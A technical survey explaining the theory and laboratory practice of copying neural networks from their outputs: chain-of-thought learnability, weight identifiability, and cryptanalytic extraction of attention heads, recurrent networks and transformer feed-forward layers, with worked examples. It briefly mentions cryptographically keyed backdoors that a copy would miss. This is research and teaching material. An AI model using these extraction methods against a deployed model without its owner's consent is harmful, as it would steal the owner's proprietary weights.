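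They define two ways of learning from randomly drawn prompts. One observer sees only the final answer to each prompt, which is the last token of the chain, and the other sees all T tokens. Both must predict the final answers to new prompts from the same source with an error rate of at most ε, and each may fail to do so with probability at most δ. Either observer can succeed without recovering the hidden rule's parameters.

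If the class contains N rules, about log N examples are enough in both cases, ignoring factors that depend on ε and δ. Many classes are infinite, so theorists use the VC dimension instead. For rules that output 0 or 1, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule that produces each possible pattern of outputs. In ordinary learning of a single output, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension.

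For a class with VC dimension D, Joshi and colleagues prove that about D·T examples suffice to learn from final answers, and that some classes need that many. With whole chains, about D·log T suffice.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) describes a class of rules that shows why this gap exists. Each rule contains a secret infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

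Suppose the secret sequence starts with 1,000 zeros and T = 1,000. The final answer is bit 1,001 of the sequence for a prompt of one zero, bit 1,002 for two zeros, and so on up to bit 2,000 for 1,000 zeros. These thousand answers can form any pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. But the whole chain from the longest prompt contains all thousand answers. The VC dimension is 1 for the class of next-token rules and T for the class of final answers.

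### Linear thresholds

The linear threshold is a simple rule with numerical parameters. It multiplies each of the last d bits by a weight, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. If d = 2, both weights are −1, and b = 1, the output is 1 unless the last two bits are both 1. From the prompt 01, the chain continues 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

Every visible step gives a linear inequality. The 1 that follows 01 means that w(2) + b ≥ 0, and the 0 that follows 11 means that w(1) + w(2) + b < 0. Linear programming, a standard method for solving linear inequalities together, finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. These may differ from the hidden weights, since doubling w(1), w(2) and b leaves every output unchanged.

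The number of examples needed is modest even without the intermediate steps. About 2^(d²) threshold rules exist on d bits, up to a constant in the exponent, so about d² final answers suffice however long the chain is. For short chains, the bound of d·T can be smaller. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the requirement for whole chains to about d. If d = 100 and T = 10,000, about 10,000 final answers or 100 whole chains are enough, ignoring constants and accuracy factors.

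The difference in computing time is far greater. When the intermediate bits are hidden, the observer doesn't know which inputs the later inequalities apply to. Joshi and colleagues prove that repeated threshold rules can compute anything that a fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuit of threshold gates can. Standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the security of RSA encryption, imply that no polynomial-time method can learn all such circuits from examples. Therefore, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict the final answers of every repeated threshold rule, even if it is allowed to be wrong 49 percent of the time. The d² examples contain enough information, as the two cipher blocks do, but no efficient calculation can extract it in every case.

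### How the cost grows with the length of the chain

Three results from 2026 settle most of what the first theorems left open about the number of examples needed. Hanneke and colleagues show that with only final answers, this number can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear, such as log T or √T, depending on the class. With whole chains, it does not depend on T, but their bound includes an extra factor that can be exponential in the VC dimension.

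Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removes that factor, even under the stricter requirement that the copy reproduce the whole chain without error. Li proves that this needs no more examples, up to a constant factor, than the worst-case requirement for learning the next token alone. A copy that makes an independent error at one step in a thousand gets through a thousand steps without error only about 37 percent of the time, and it would need about one error in 100,000 steps to be right on 99 percent of chains. Reaching that accuracy might seem to require many more examples, but the steps can be learned together because the same rule produces all of them.

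Li's method is impractical because it has to compare all the chains the class could produce and repeat this for each new prompt. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieve the same bound for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They draw several random samples from the observed chains and fit a rule to each. The rules then vote on every token. For T = 1,000 and a failure probability of 1 percent, 18 rules are enough.

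Voting helps because different rules tend to fail at different steps. A single rule that fits all the observed chains may still fail somewhere in a new one, and Li shows that this can make the number of examples needed grow with log T. The vote is correct throughout a chain if most rules are right at each step. With more than two possible tokens, Altabaa and colleagues' bound on the number of examples is within a factor of about log K of the optimum, where K is the vocabulary size.

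The table compares the requirements for both kinds of access, without constants and accuracy factors.

| Class of rules | Final answers only | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| N rules | log N examples | log N examples |
| VC dimension D, binary tokens | Up to D·T examples | D examples |
| Linear thresholds on d bits | At most d² or d·T examples, whichever is smaller | d examples |
| Computing time for linear thresholds | Not polynomial, under cryptographic assumptions | Polynomial |

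### Adversarial prompts and random tokens

The results above assume that all prompts come from the same source. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) instead lets an adversary choose each prompt. The observer predicts the final answer and sees feedback before the next prompt. The measure of difficulty is the number of mistakes even the best observer must make.

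For a single step, the smallest number of mistakes an observer can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension L of the class, which is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. If L is finite, an observer who sees the whole chain after each prediction can limit mistakes to L, however long the chains are. If the observer sees only final answers, the number can grow with the logarithm of the chain length, but no faster. For linear thresholds, it is of order d² with either kind of feedback. The difference between whole chains and final answers is again larger when the method must be efficient. A polynomial-time method makes at most about d²·log d mistakes with whole chains, but under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep the number polynomial with final answers alone.

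All these results assume a deterministic rule, as in greedy decoding. When a model samples its tokens, hiding the intermediate ones can hinder an observer much more. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that some pairs of random generators are easy to tell apart from single steps, but that an observer who sees only the last token of a long chain needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

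For example, one generator might copy the last bit with probability 3/4 and flip it with probability 1/4, while another does the reverse. A few dozen visible steps are usually enough to tell them apart. But each hidden step halves the starting bit's influence, so after 11 hidden steps, the final bit matches the starting bit with probability 0.50024 for the first generator and 0.49976 for the second. Distinguishing them then takes on the order of 4¹¹, or about four million, final bits.

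### Models that withhold their reasoning

When a language model's reasoning tokens are hidden, customers see something closer to final answers than to whole chains, so the good guarantees for whole chains no longer apply. A summary of the reasoning doesn't restore them, because the methods need the actual tokens to fit each step.

Hidden steps also weaken identifiability. Two generators might give the same answers, but one writes 0 before each answer and the other writes 1. An observer who never sees the extra token can't tell which generator is running, even with unlimited data. Seeing the whole chain would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't determine the weights of the network that implements either.

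However, the theorems do not show that hidden reasoning makes a particular model impossible to copy. They treat the answer as a single token, but a chatbot often writes hundreds of visible tokens after its hidden reasoning, each depending on the visible tokens before it. The theorems about final answers also assume that the observer cannot choose prompts, whereas a customer can. A customer can also ask the model to explain its steps in the visible answer, although that explanation may differ from the hidden reasoning.

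Complete reasoning chains may not be enough if they come from more than one model. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study two threshold rules in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that always agree on the final answer but reach it through different steps. Each prompt comes with the chain of only one rule, and a hidden pattern determines which. Under cryptographic assumptions, learning to predict the answers can be hard even when every chain is labelled with its source. The observer can fit each rule on the prompts where its chains are available, but may not know which fitted rule to trust on a new prompt. An efficient method exists if the observer can instead choose prompts and ask either source for its chain.

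### Does worst-case hardness apply to trained models?

The hardness results show that a class can contain models that no efficient method can recover, but trained language models may be much easier to recover. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are hard to learn in the worst case, but researchers believe that fitting the next token is easy in practice when the training data contain rich and consistent reasoning.

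Trained networks also differ from ciphers in ways that an observer can exploit. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) notes that changing a single input bit significantly alters the nonlinear behavior of a block cipher. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to a typical input leaves every neuron on the same side of zero, so the output changes linearly. The logit matrices that Golowich and colleagues measured had far more structure than random numbers, although low-rank approximations of these matrices still left considerable errors.

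This evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary language ability is as hard to copy as a cipher. The evidence is weaker for models with hidden reasoning, because the logit rank measurements included the whole text. Developers often train models to reason in steps because some problems are hard to answer directly, and an observer who sees only the answers faces a similar difficulty.

A copy that performs well on ordinary prompts may still lack a component of the model that is hard to recover. Gerault and colleagues consider networks with a secret backdoor that changes their behavior on a particular input. If a cryptographic key controls the backdoor, an observer could build a copy that matches the model on almost every prompt and never discover the backdoor.

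## Theorems on recovering network weights with freely chosen inputs

An observer with value queries chooses every input, whereas in a chain the model computes most of its own inputs. For some networks, including a single layer of attention, such an observer can recover every effective parameter with a modest number of queries. The main practical obstacle is precision, since some of these methods fail when the outputs are given to only the usual sixteen digits.

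### When the function determines the weights

The oldest theorems assume that the observer knows the network's output for every possible input. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight does not change the network's output. For example, 3·tanh(2x + 1) equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1).

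Sussmann proved that sign flips and reorderings are the only symmetries of these networks, unless some neurons are redundant. For ten neurons, reordering alone gives about 3.6 million equivalent settings, and sign flips multiply that by 1,024, to about 3.7 billion.

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies networks with redundant neurons. A neuron is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if another neuron has the same incoming weight and bias, or has both negated. For example, 3·tanh(x + 1) + 2·tanh(−x − 1) equals tanh(x + 1), and so does a·tanh(x + 1) + (a − 1)·tanh(−x − 1) for every a, so a cannot be determined from the network's outputs. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that reduces a network to a canonical form by merging redundant neurons, making the remaining incoming weights positive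 and sorting the neurons. Two networks have the same canonical form exactly when they compute the same function.

*For neural networks, function determines form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1992) extends uniqueness results to recurrent networks. The network's state s changes at the rate σ(A·s + B·u), where u is a known input and σ acts on each coordinate separately, and the observer sees C·s. For generic weights and a suitable odd function σ such as tanh, the input-output behavior determines A, B and C up to reordering and sign flips of the state's coordinates.

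This is a much smaller ambiguity than in a linear system, where any change of basis leaves the outputs unchanged. Here, the rule keeps its form only if changing basis before applying σ gives the same result as changing it after, and most changes of basis fail this test. For example, tanh(p) + tanh(q) is not tanh(p + q), and 2·tanh(p) is not tanh(2p). Only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs work for every state.

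The theorem requires inputs that the observer can vary freely. If the network receives its own output as input, so that u = C·s, the rule becomes σ((A + BC)·s). The run then depends on A and B only through A + BC, as in the linear chain.

Charles Fefferman proved uniqueness for tanh networks with many layers in 1994. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, restate the conditions:

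- Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the outputs come from the last layer.
- Every bias is nonzero, and no two neurons in a layer have the same bias.
- The weights from one neuron to two neurons in the next layer never have certain simple ratios. If the next layer has ten neurons, the ratio must not be a fraction with a denominator of 10,000 or less.

Under these conditions, the function determines the number of layers, their widths and all weights, up to reordering within layers and sign flips.

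Fefferman's proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. For a neuron tanh(ωx + θ), these points are x = (−θ + iπ(k + ½))/ω for every integer k. If ω = 2 and θ = 1, they lie on the vertical line through −0.5, at intervals of π/2. The spacing gives the size of ω, and the position of the line gives θ/ω = 0.5, so (ω, θ) is either (2, 1) or its sign flip, (−2, −1). In a deeper network, the points form a more complicated pattern that encodes the whole architecture.

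Vlačić and Bölcskei removed Fefferman's special conditions. For tanh networks of any feedforward shape, their theorem requires only that every neuron leads to an output and that no two neurons with the same inputs are copies of each other, up to sign. The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU, where some networks compute the same function although no symmetry of a single layer connects them. Even a slight change to ReLU, such as capping it at 1, can create new ambiguities. The capped function ρ satisfies ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1), so one neuron can be split into two, and each of those can be split again, without changing the output.

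### From the whole function to finitely many inputs

None of these theorems gives a method for computing the weights, and no observer can query every input. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that knowing the function on just part of its domain can only increase the ambiguity about the weights.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, September 2026) proves that a finite number of inputs often suffices. The theorem covers networks whose output is an analytic function of the inputs and parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Tanh networks and stacks of softmax attention layers are examples. If the network has q parameters, almost every choice of 2q + 1 inputs distinguishes any two parameter settings that compute different functions. The older result on experiments with dynamical systems gives the same number.

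A rough count explains the number. Two networks have 2q parameters in total. Requiring them to agree on a generic input adds an equation, which lowers the dimension of the set of remaining pairs by at least one. After 2q inputs, at most isolated pairs of different networks remain, and one more generic input rules those out.

The theorem fails for ReLU networks. For example, the function

ReLU(x − 0.31) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.32) + ReLU(x − 0.33)

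is a small triangular bump between 0.31 and 0.33 and zero everywhere else. An observer who has queried 0.30 and 0.40 but nothing between them can't detect the bump or measure its height. However many inputs the observer tries, a narrower bump fits between them. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case: with enough random inputs, any ReLU network of the same shape that matches all the outputs is probably close to the target on average.

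Even for analytic networks, some choices of inputs fail. Sarangi and colleagues construct cases in which up to 2q − 2 inputs are not enough, even after small changes to those inputs. The theorem also establishes only identifiability and gives no efficient way to compute the weights from the outputs. A network with a billion parameters would require about two billion exact outputs.

The inputs must also be independent of the hidden network, but a chain's inputs depend on it. For example, a chain that starts at a fixed point repeats the same input at every step, so the observer sees only one input however long the run is.

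A chain that approaches a fixed point without reaching it is more informative in theory. An analytic function of one variable is determined by its values at infinitely many points that converge to a limit, so an endless, exact run would determine the rule everywhere. In practice, the later points soon become too close for the observer to tell apart. In higher dimensions, the run may also stay on a line or surface, in which case it doesn't determine the function elsewhere, as in the linear run that started from (1, 0).

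### One attention head

Bhattamishra and colleagues give an explicit method for a single attention head whose output is one number. The input is a sequence of vectors x(1), …, x(N), which play the role of tokens. As in the layer of Ildiz and colleagues, position i has the score x(i)ᵀ·W·x(N), and softmax turns the scores into weights α(i). The output is

Σ α(i)·(vᵀ·x(i)).

The vector v assigns a value to each token. With vectors of length d, the unknowns are the d entries of v and the d² entries of W.

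The observer begins with sequences of one token. Softmax gives a single token a weight of 1 whatever its score, so W has no effect and the output is vᵀ·x(1). The observer then finds each entry of v by sending the basis vector that has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere.

With two tokens, softmax becomes the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first score minus the second. To find the entry W(i, j), the observer sends e(i) + e(j) followed by e(j), where e(i) is the i-th basis vector. The scores differ by exactly W(i, j), because the part that comes from e(j) cancels. If the first token receives weight α, the output is

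y = v(j) + α·v(i).

The observer knows v already and can solve for α. Inverting the sigmoid then gives W(i, j) = ln(α/(1 − α)).

For example, suppose the one-token queries show that v(1) = 2. To find W(1, 1), the observer sends 2·e(1) followed by e(1). These tokens have values 4 and 2, and the output is 3.5. Since 3.5 = 2 + 2α, the attention weight on the first token is α = 0.75, so W(1, 1) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

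If v(i) = 0, shifting attention between the two tokens doesn't change the output, so the observer can't learn W(i, j) from this query. The observer can instead add another basis vector e(p) with v(p) ≠ 0 to the first token, obtain the sum W(i, j) + W(p, j), and subtract the known W(p, j). W remains hidden only if v is zero everywhere, because the output is then always zero.

The method takes d queries for v and d² for W, one per unknown. The observer inverts the sigmoid to turn each answer into a linear equation. Fitting the same head to random examples is much harder because the usual training objectives are not convex.

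Real attention heads require still fewer measurements because W has low rank. It is the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, which pass through a space of dimension r, usually much smaller than d, so its rank is at most r. With d = 4,096 and r = 128, typical sizes for a large model, W has about 16.8 million entries but only about 1.03 million degrees of freedom. Bhattamishra and colleagues choose random vectors a and b and send a + b followed by b, which reveals aᵀ·W·b. On the order of r·d such measurements determine W with high probability. The observer recovers W by finding the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values that fits all the measurements, a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently.

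### Noisy answers

Inverting the sigmoid can amplify errors. If the true attention weight is 0.75, an error of 0.001 changes the recovered entry by about 0.005. But weights of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to entries of 6.9 and 9.2, so an error of less than 0.001 in the weight can change the recovered entry by 2.3.

Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the tokens. Let M be a known upper bound on the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The observer scales e(i) by 1/M and e(j) by ½, which reduces the score difference to W(i, j)/(2M). This lies between −½ and ½, so α stays between about 0.38 and 0.62, where the inverse of the sigmoid is not steep. The method still needs d + d² queries.

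The required precision is high, however. Assume that v has length at most 1 and that its nonzero entries are at least μ in size. The proof guarantees an error of at most ε in W if each answer is accurate to within about

μ·ε / (80·M²·d).

For d = 100, M = 10, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻⁹. The formula is a sufficient condition, so less precise answers may also work.

Recovery is possible even if the observer learns only whether the output is positive. The observer uses binary search, which takes few queries, to find the sizes of the two tokens at which the output's sign changes, and computes W(i, j) from them. The scale of v cannot be recovered, because doubling v never changes the sign. The method requires every entry of v to be well away from zero. It also needs a very accurate estimate of v's direction, which the observer gets by averaging answers to random queries. The bound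 on the number of queries is polynomial in the relevant quantities, but for the same d, M and ε, with v of length 1 and all its entries at least 0.05 in absolute value, it exceeds 10²¹, which is far from practical.

### What no query can reveal about attention

The observer recovers the product W = Kᵀ·Q but not the key matrix K and query matrix Q separately. For any invertible r × r matrix S, replacing K with Sᵀ·K and Q with S⁻¹·Q leaves W unchanged, because S and S⁻¹ cancel. With r = 128, no output depends on the 16,384 entries of S. The observer also cannot separately recover the matrices that produce v, because the same kind of cancellation applies to them.

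A layer with several heads adds their outputs. If two heads have the same W, they always distribute attention in the same way, so their combined output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. Heads with value vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2) are then indistinguishable from heads with (4, 1) and (0, 1), since both pairs add up to (4, 2). If the vectors add up to zero, the two heads cancel, and even their shared W cannot be recovered.

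Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that multi-head attention is not identifiable from queries, using heads with equal W. The proof rules out a guarantee of unique recovery for all parameter settings. It does not show that typical settings are ambiguous, because two W matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being equal.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, handle the exceptions with a canonical form. They merge heads that have the same W by adding their value vectors, and remove any resulting head whose value vector is zero. They prove that two layers give the same outputs if and only if their canonical forms contain the same heads, in any order. Two layers that give the same outputs on all sequences of three tokens also give the same outputs on all other sequences.

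Comparing the canonical forms of two known attention layers is also an easy way to check whether they compute the same function. Bhattamishra and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could decide this. Jagielski and colleagues showed that the corresponding problem for ReLU networks is NP-hard.

Yüksel and colleagues described an ambiguity in which two heads together act like one. It requires heads that attend to a single position and give the others no weight. When scores are finite, softmax gives every position some weight, so two heads with different W can't exactly imitate one if the vectors can be chosen freely.

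### Separating several heads

The single-head method doesn't work directly on several heads because inverting the sigmoid requires each head's output separately, and the observer sees only the sum of the outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues solve a special case in which the heads act on perpendicular subspaces that the observer knows, so inputs from one subspace affect only one head.

In August 2026, two teams published methods that do without known subspaces. Kim and Kim separate the heads by repeating a token. The observer picks two vectors u and q and sends q + u followed by m copies of q. For head h, let r(h) = exp(uᵀ·W(h)·q). The first token then receives attention weight r(h)/(m + r(h)), which falls as m grows. Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

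R(m) = Σ c(h)·r(h)/(m + r(h)), with c(h) = uᵀ·v(h),

where the sum runs over the heads.

Suppose there are two heads, and the observer measures R(1) = 7/4, R(2) = 19/15, R(3) = 1 and R(4) = 29/35. With two heads, R must be a fraction with a numerator of degree at most 1 and a denominator of degree 2. The four values give four linear equations for its unknown coefficients, and the solution is

R(m) = (5m + 9)/(m² + 4m + 3) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3).

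The denominator is zero at m = −1 and m = −3, so r is 1 for one head and 3 for the other. Their score differences are ln 1 = 0 and ln 3. The numerators 2 and 3 equal c·r, so c is 2 for the first head and 1 for the second. In general, H heads require 2H values of m. The calculation resembles the one for linear systems, where the roots of a polynomial gave the eigenvalues.

The result is an unordered list, so the observer must still work out which entries from different queries belong to the same head. Kim and Kim match them by using the additivity of score differences. Suppose the vector u(1) gives score differences 0 and 1.1, u(2) gives 0.5 and 2.0, and u(1) + u(2) gives 1.6 and 2.0. Since 1.6 = 1.1 + 0.5 and 2.0 = 0 + 2.0, one head has the values 1.1 and 0.5, and the other has 0 and 2.0. The wrong pairing would have given 0.5 and 3.1. With randomly chosen vectors, this check identifies the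 right pairing with probability 1. The observer then solves linear equations for every W(h) and v(h).

The method combines d vectors u with d vectors q, which gives d² pairs. Matching the heads takes another d − 1 pairs with sums of the u vectors and d(d − 1) with sums of the q vectors, for a total of 2d² − 1. Each pair needs 2H queries. One further query sends a single token, and the observer can calculate all other one-token outputs once the value vectors are known. The total is

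2H·(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1.

For d = 64 and H = 8, this is 131,057 queries for 33,280 unknown numbers, or about four queries per number. The observer can choose all the sequences in advance, and none is longer than 2H + 1 = 17 tokens. If the observer knows only an upper limit on the number of heads, that limit replaces H in the formula.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, also recover a canonical form in polynomial time. Both teams extend their methods to attention followed by a ReLU feed-forward layer.

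A language model's customer can repeat a token in text, but Kim and Kim's method also needs sums of token vectors, which generally don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. APIs don't return the output of a single attention layer either.

### Why small output errors can ruin recovery

Kim and Kim tested their algorithm on randomly generated layers, with outputs and calculations accurate to 180 digits. It recovered every head in every test, including those with d = 128 and H = 8, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They then rounded the outputs to 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen significant digits, but kept the later calculations at high precision. The table shows how often the total error in each head stayed below 0.01.

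| Vector length d | Heads H | Successful recoveries out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

Heads with similar scores are hard to separate. Suppose two heads contribute 1/(m + 1) and 1/(m + 1.02) to R(m). A single head contributing 2/(m + 1.01) would give almost the same total. At m = 1, the two totals are 0.99505 and 0.99502, and the difference shrinks as m grows. The problem gets worse with more heads because the observer has to separate more curves of nearly the same shape.

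For any fixed layer and suitable queries, the error in the parameters is at most proportional to the error in the outputs, provided the output error is small enough. The constant of proportionality depends on the layer and the queries, and it varied by more than eight orders of magnitude in tests with added noise.

No algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Kim and Kim construct an example with vectors that have one entry, so each head has two parameters, w and v. The first layer has heads with w = 0 and w = 0.000001, and the second has heads with w = 1 and w = 1.000001. In both layers, the two heads have v = 1 and v = −1, so they almost cancel. If all tokens lie between −1 and 1, neither layer produces an output larger than one millionth. An observer whose readings can be wrong by that much may see zero every time and so can't tell the layers apart, although their parameters differ by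 1.

Larger tokens magnify the outputs, but for any finite number of queries and any fixed error, some heads cancel so closely that the observer cannot detect them. The observer can still make an accurate functional copy on the same range of tokens. In this example, a model that always outputs zero matches either layer to within one millionth.

The failures on random layers may be partly due to the algorithm. Wang and colleagues tested their whole attack in finite precision and recovered a layer with d = 8 and six heads to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Finite precision can mean many more than sixteen digits, so this result doesn't show that 64-bit outputs would be enough.

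## Laboratory experiments that extract recurrent networks and transformer blocks

Researchers test extraction methods on networks whose weights they already have. An attack program queries the network without access to the weights, and the researchers compare what it recovers with the original. By late 2026, such experiments had covered recurrent networks and complete transformer blocks with a million parameters. In all of them, the attack program could choose inputs far more freely than an API customer can.

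### Kinks in ReLU networks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, introduced the method on which most of this work builds. Along a line of inputs, a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the hidden network is

y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) + ReLU(x₁ + 5x₂ + 10).

The observer keeps x₂ at 0 and increases x₁ from 0. At x₁ = 2, the first neuron switches on and the slope of y jumps. Just before this kink, y changes by 1 per unit of x₁ and by 5 per unit of x₂, and just after it, by 7 and 8. The second neuron contributes equally to both pairs of rates, so subtracting them cancels it and leaves (6, 3), which is 3 times the first neuron's weights. The kink's position gives the bias, because 6·2 + 3·0 − 12 = 0. The first neuron therefore contributes ReLU(6x₁ + 3x₂ − 12) to y,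 which equals 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4).

The jump doesn't show on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, flipping the sign of a neuron's input changes the output only by a linear function, which other neurons could also produce. The observer therefore has to determine each neuron's sign separately. Once the first layer is known, the observer can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

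In 2020, this method extracted a network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries, but its search for signs took exponential time. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced that search with a polynomial-time method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic was enough, although they warned that rounding errors could accumulate in much deeper networks.

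Depth caused two other problems. Near a given kink, some neurons in the previous layer are switched off, so the observer can't measure the weights attached to them and has to combine measurements from several kinks. Noise from later layers also disturbs the measurements. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems and consistently extracted at least eight layers of networks trained on small images. Earlier methods had barely managed three at similar widths.

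Smooth activation functions have no kinks, but many of them are nearly linear outside a narrow region. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) compare the output on the two sides of that region. They recover the weights and biases of networks that use functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in transformers, and can also identify an unknown activation function. For several functions, part of the work is easier than for ReLU.

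Some services return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The boundary between inputs with different labels bends wherever it crosses a neuron's switching point, so the observer can measure the bends instead of the kinks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted trained networks this way. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 random test vectors, but agreement on real images could differ.

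### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is the closest laboratory case to a chain, because its hidden state feeds back into itself. The state follows

h(t) = ReLU(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the input at step t, W holds the weights on that input, and U holds the weights on the previous state. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, report the first cryptanalytic extraction of such networks. The observer chooses the input sequence and receives either the numerical output or only a label. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack on five architectures, with up to three recurrent layers stacked on top of each other, for both kinds of answer.

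A recurrent network that reads 1,024 inputs becomes a feedforward network at least 1,024 layers deep when its steps are written out. Wei and colleagues avoid this depth by choosing inputs that make the network behave like a much shallower one, whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers and not on the length of the sequence. With a single recurrent layer, for example, an observer could fix all but the last two inputs. The earlier steps would then contribute a constant, and the varying inputs would pass through only two layers of neurons. In one experiment with numerical outputs, Wei and colleagues extended the sequence from 20 steps to 1,024 while keeping the target parameters the same.

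Sharing weights across time steps helps because an observer who has recovered W and U once has them for every step. It also creates a difficulty, since the weights must fit together when the state returns as input. Take a network with one neuron, no bias and a starting state of zero:

h(t) = ReLU(2x(t) + 0.5·h(t−1)), y = 3·h(2).

For two inputs, the output is

y = 3·ReLU(2x(2) + 0.5·ReLU(2x(1))) = 3·ReLU(2x(2) + ReLU(x(1))).

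A method for feedforward networks may return the second form, which is correct for every pair of inputs. In that form, the weight on the previous state appears to be 1. If the observer used that weight in a recurrent network with input weight 2, then after an input of 1 followed by zeros, the copy's state would stay at 2, while the true state would halve at each step (2, 1, 0.5).

The error arises because the second form measures the first state in units twice as large. The observer can detect this from the recovered input weights, which are 1 at the first step and 2 at the second. Dividing the apparent recurrent weight by 2 gives the correct value, 0.5. In larger networks, the neurons may also appear in a different order at each step. Wei and colleagues therefore added an alignment procedure that makes the orders and scales consistent, so the observer can reuse the same weights at every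 step.

Stacked networks are harder to recover because the equivalent feedforward model contains coupled branches, which rule out the standard method for finding signs and make it harder to tell which measurements belong to the same neuron. Wei and colleagues use the recovered input weights to group the measurements, then recover the remaining recurrent weights with their signs. They also developed a technique for neurons that are otherwise difficult to recover.

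The experiment shows that a hidden state that feeds back into itself doesn't prevent recovery when the observer controls every input. In a full chain, the observer would lose that control because the output V·h(t−1) would return as the next input. The state would then depend on U and W only through U + W·V, as in the linear and tanh systems.

### Feed-forward layers of transformers

A transformer block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and the feed-forward layer usually holds more of the parameters. In some designs, the feed-forward layer is a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Each neuron adds curvature to the output only along the direction of its weights. The curvature at any input is therefore a mixture of contributions along the same set of directions, and an observer who measures it at several inputs can try to separate those contributions.

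Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, copied feed-forward networks from image-recognition transformers. They used 8,193 queries to measure curvature by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. The weight directions they recovered had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, which corresponds to angles of roughly 23 and 20 degrees. They then kept these directions fixed and fitted the other parameters to further outputs. When they replaced the original network with the copy, the transformer chose the same class as before for over 92 percent of images.

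Many recent language models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the input. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, extract such layers by querying both x and −x. With one neuron and one input number, the layer computes

f(x) = SiLU(a·x)·(b·x)·c, where SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2).

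The average of f(x) and f(−x) contains only the first part of SiLU and equals ½·a·bc·x². Half their difference contains only the second part. It is close to ¼·a²·bc·x³ for small x, and to ½·|a|·bc·x² for large positive x, where tanh levels off at 1 or −1.

Suppose the observer finds that half the difference is close to 3x³ for small inputs and to 3x² for large ones. Then a²·bc = 12 and |a|·bc = 6. Dividing gives |a| = 2, so bc = 3. If the average is −3x², then a·bc is negative, so a = −2. The observer can't determine b and c individually. When a layer has many neurons, Shi and Fu first use curvature to find each neuron's direction.

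They tested the method on trained layers from published Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For six Qwen layers, they used all 1,024 input coordinates and 128 of the outputs. The median output error was below 0.001 percent in every layer when the target ran at high precision. In a Llama test limited to 256 input coordinates, they recovered the directions of all 8,192 neurons.

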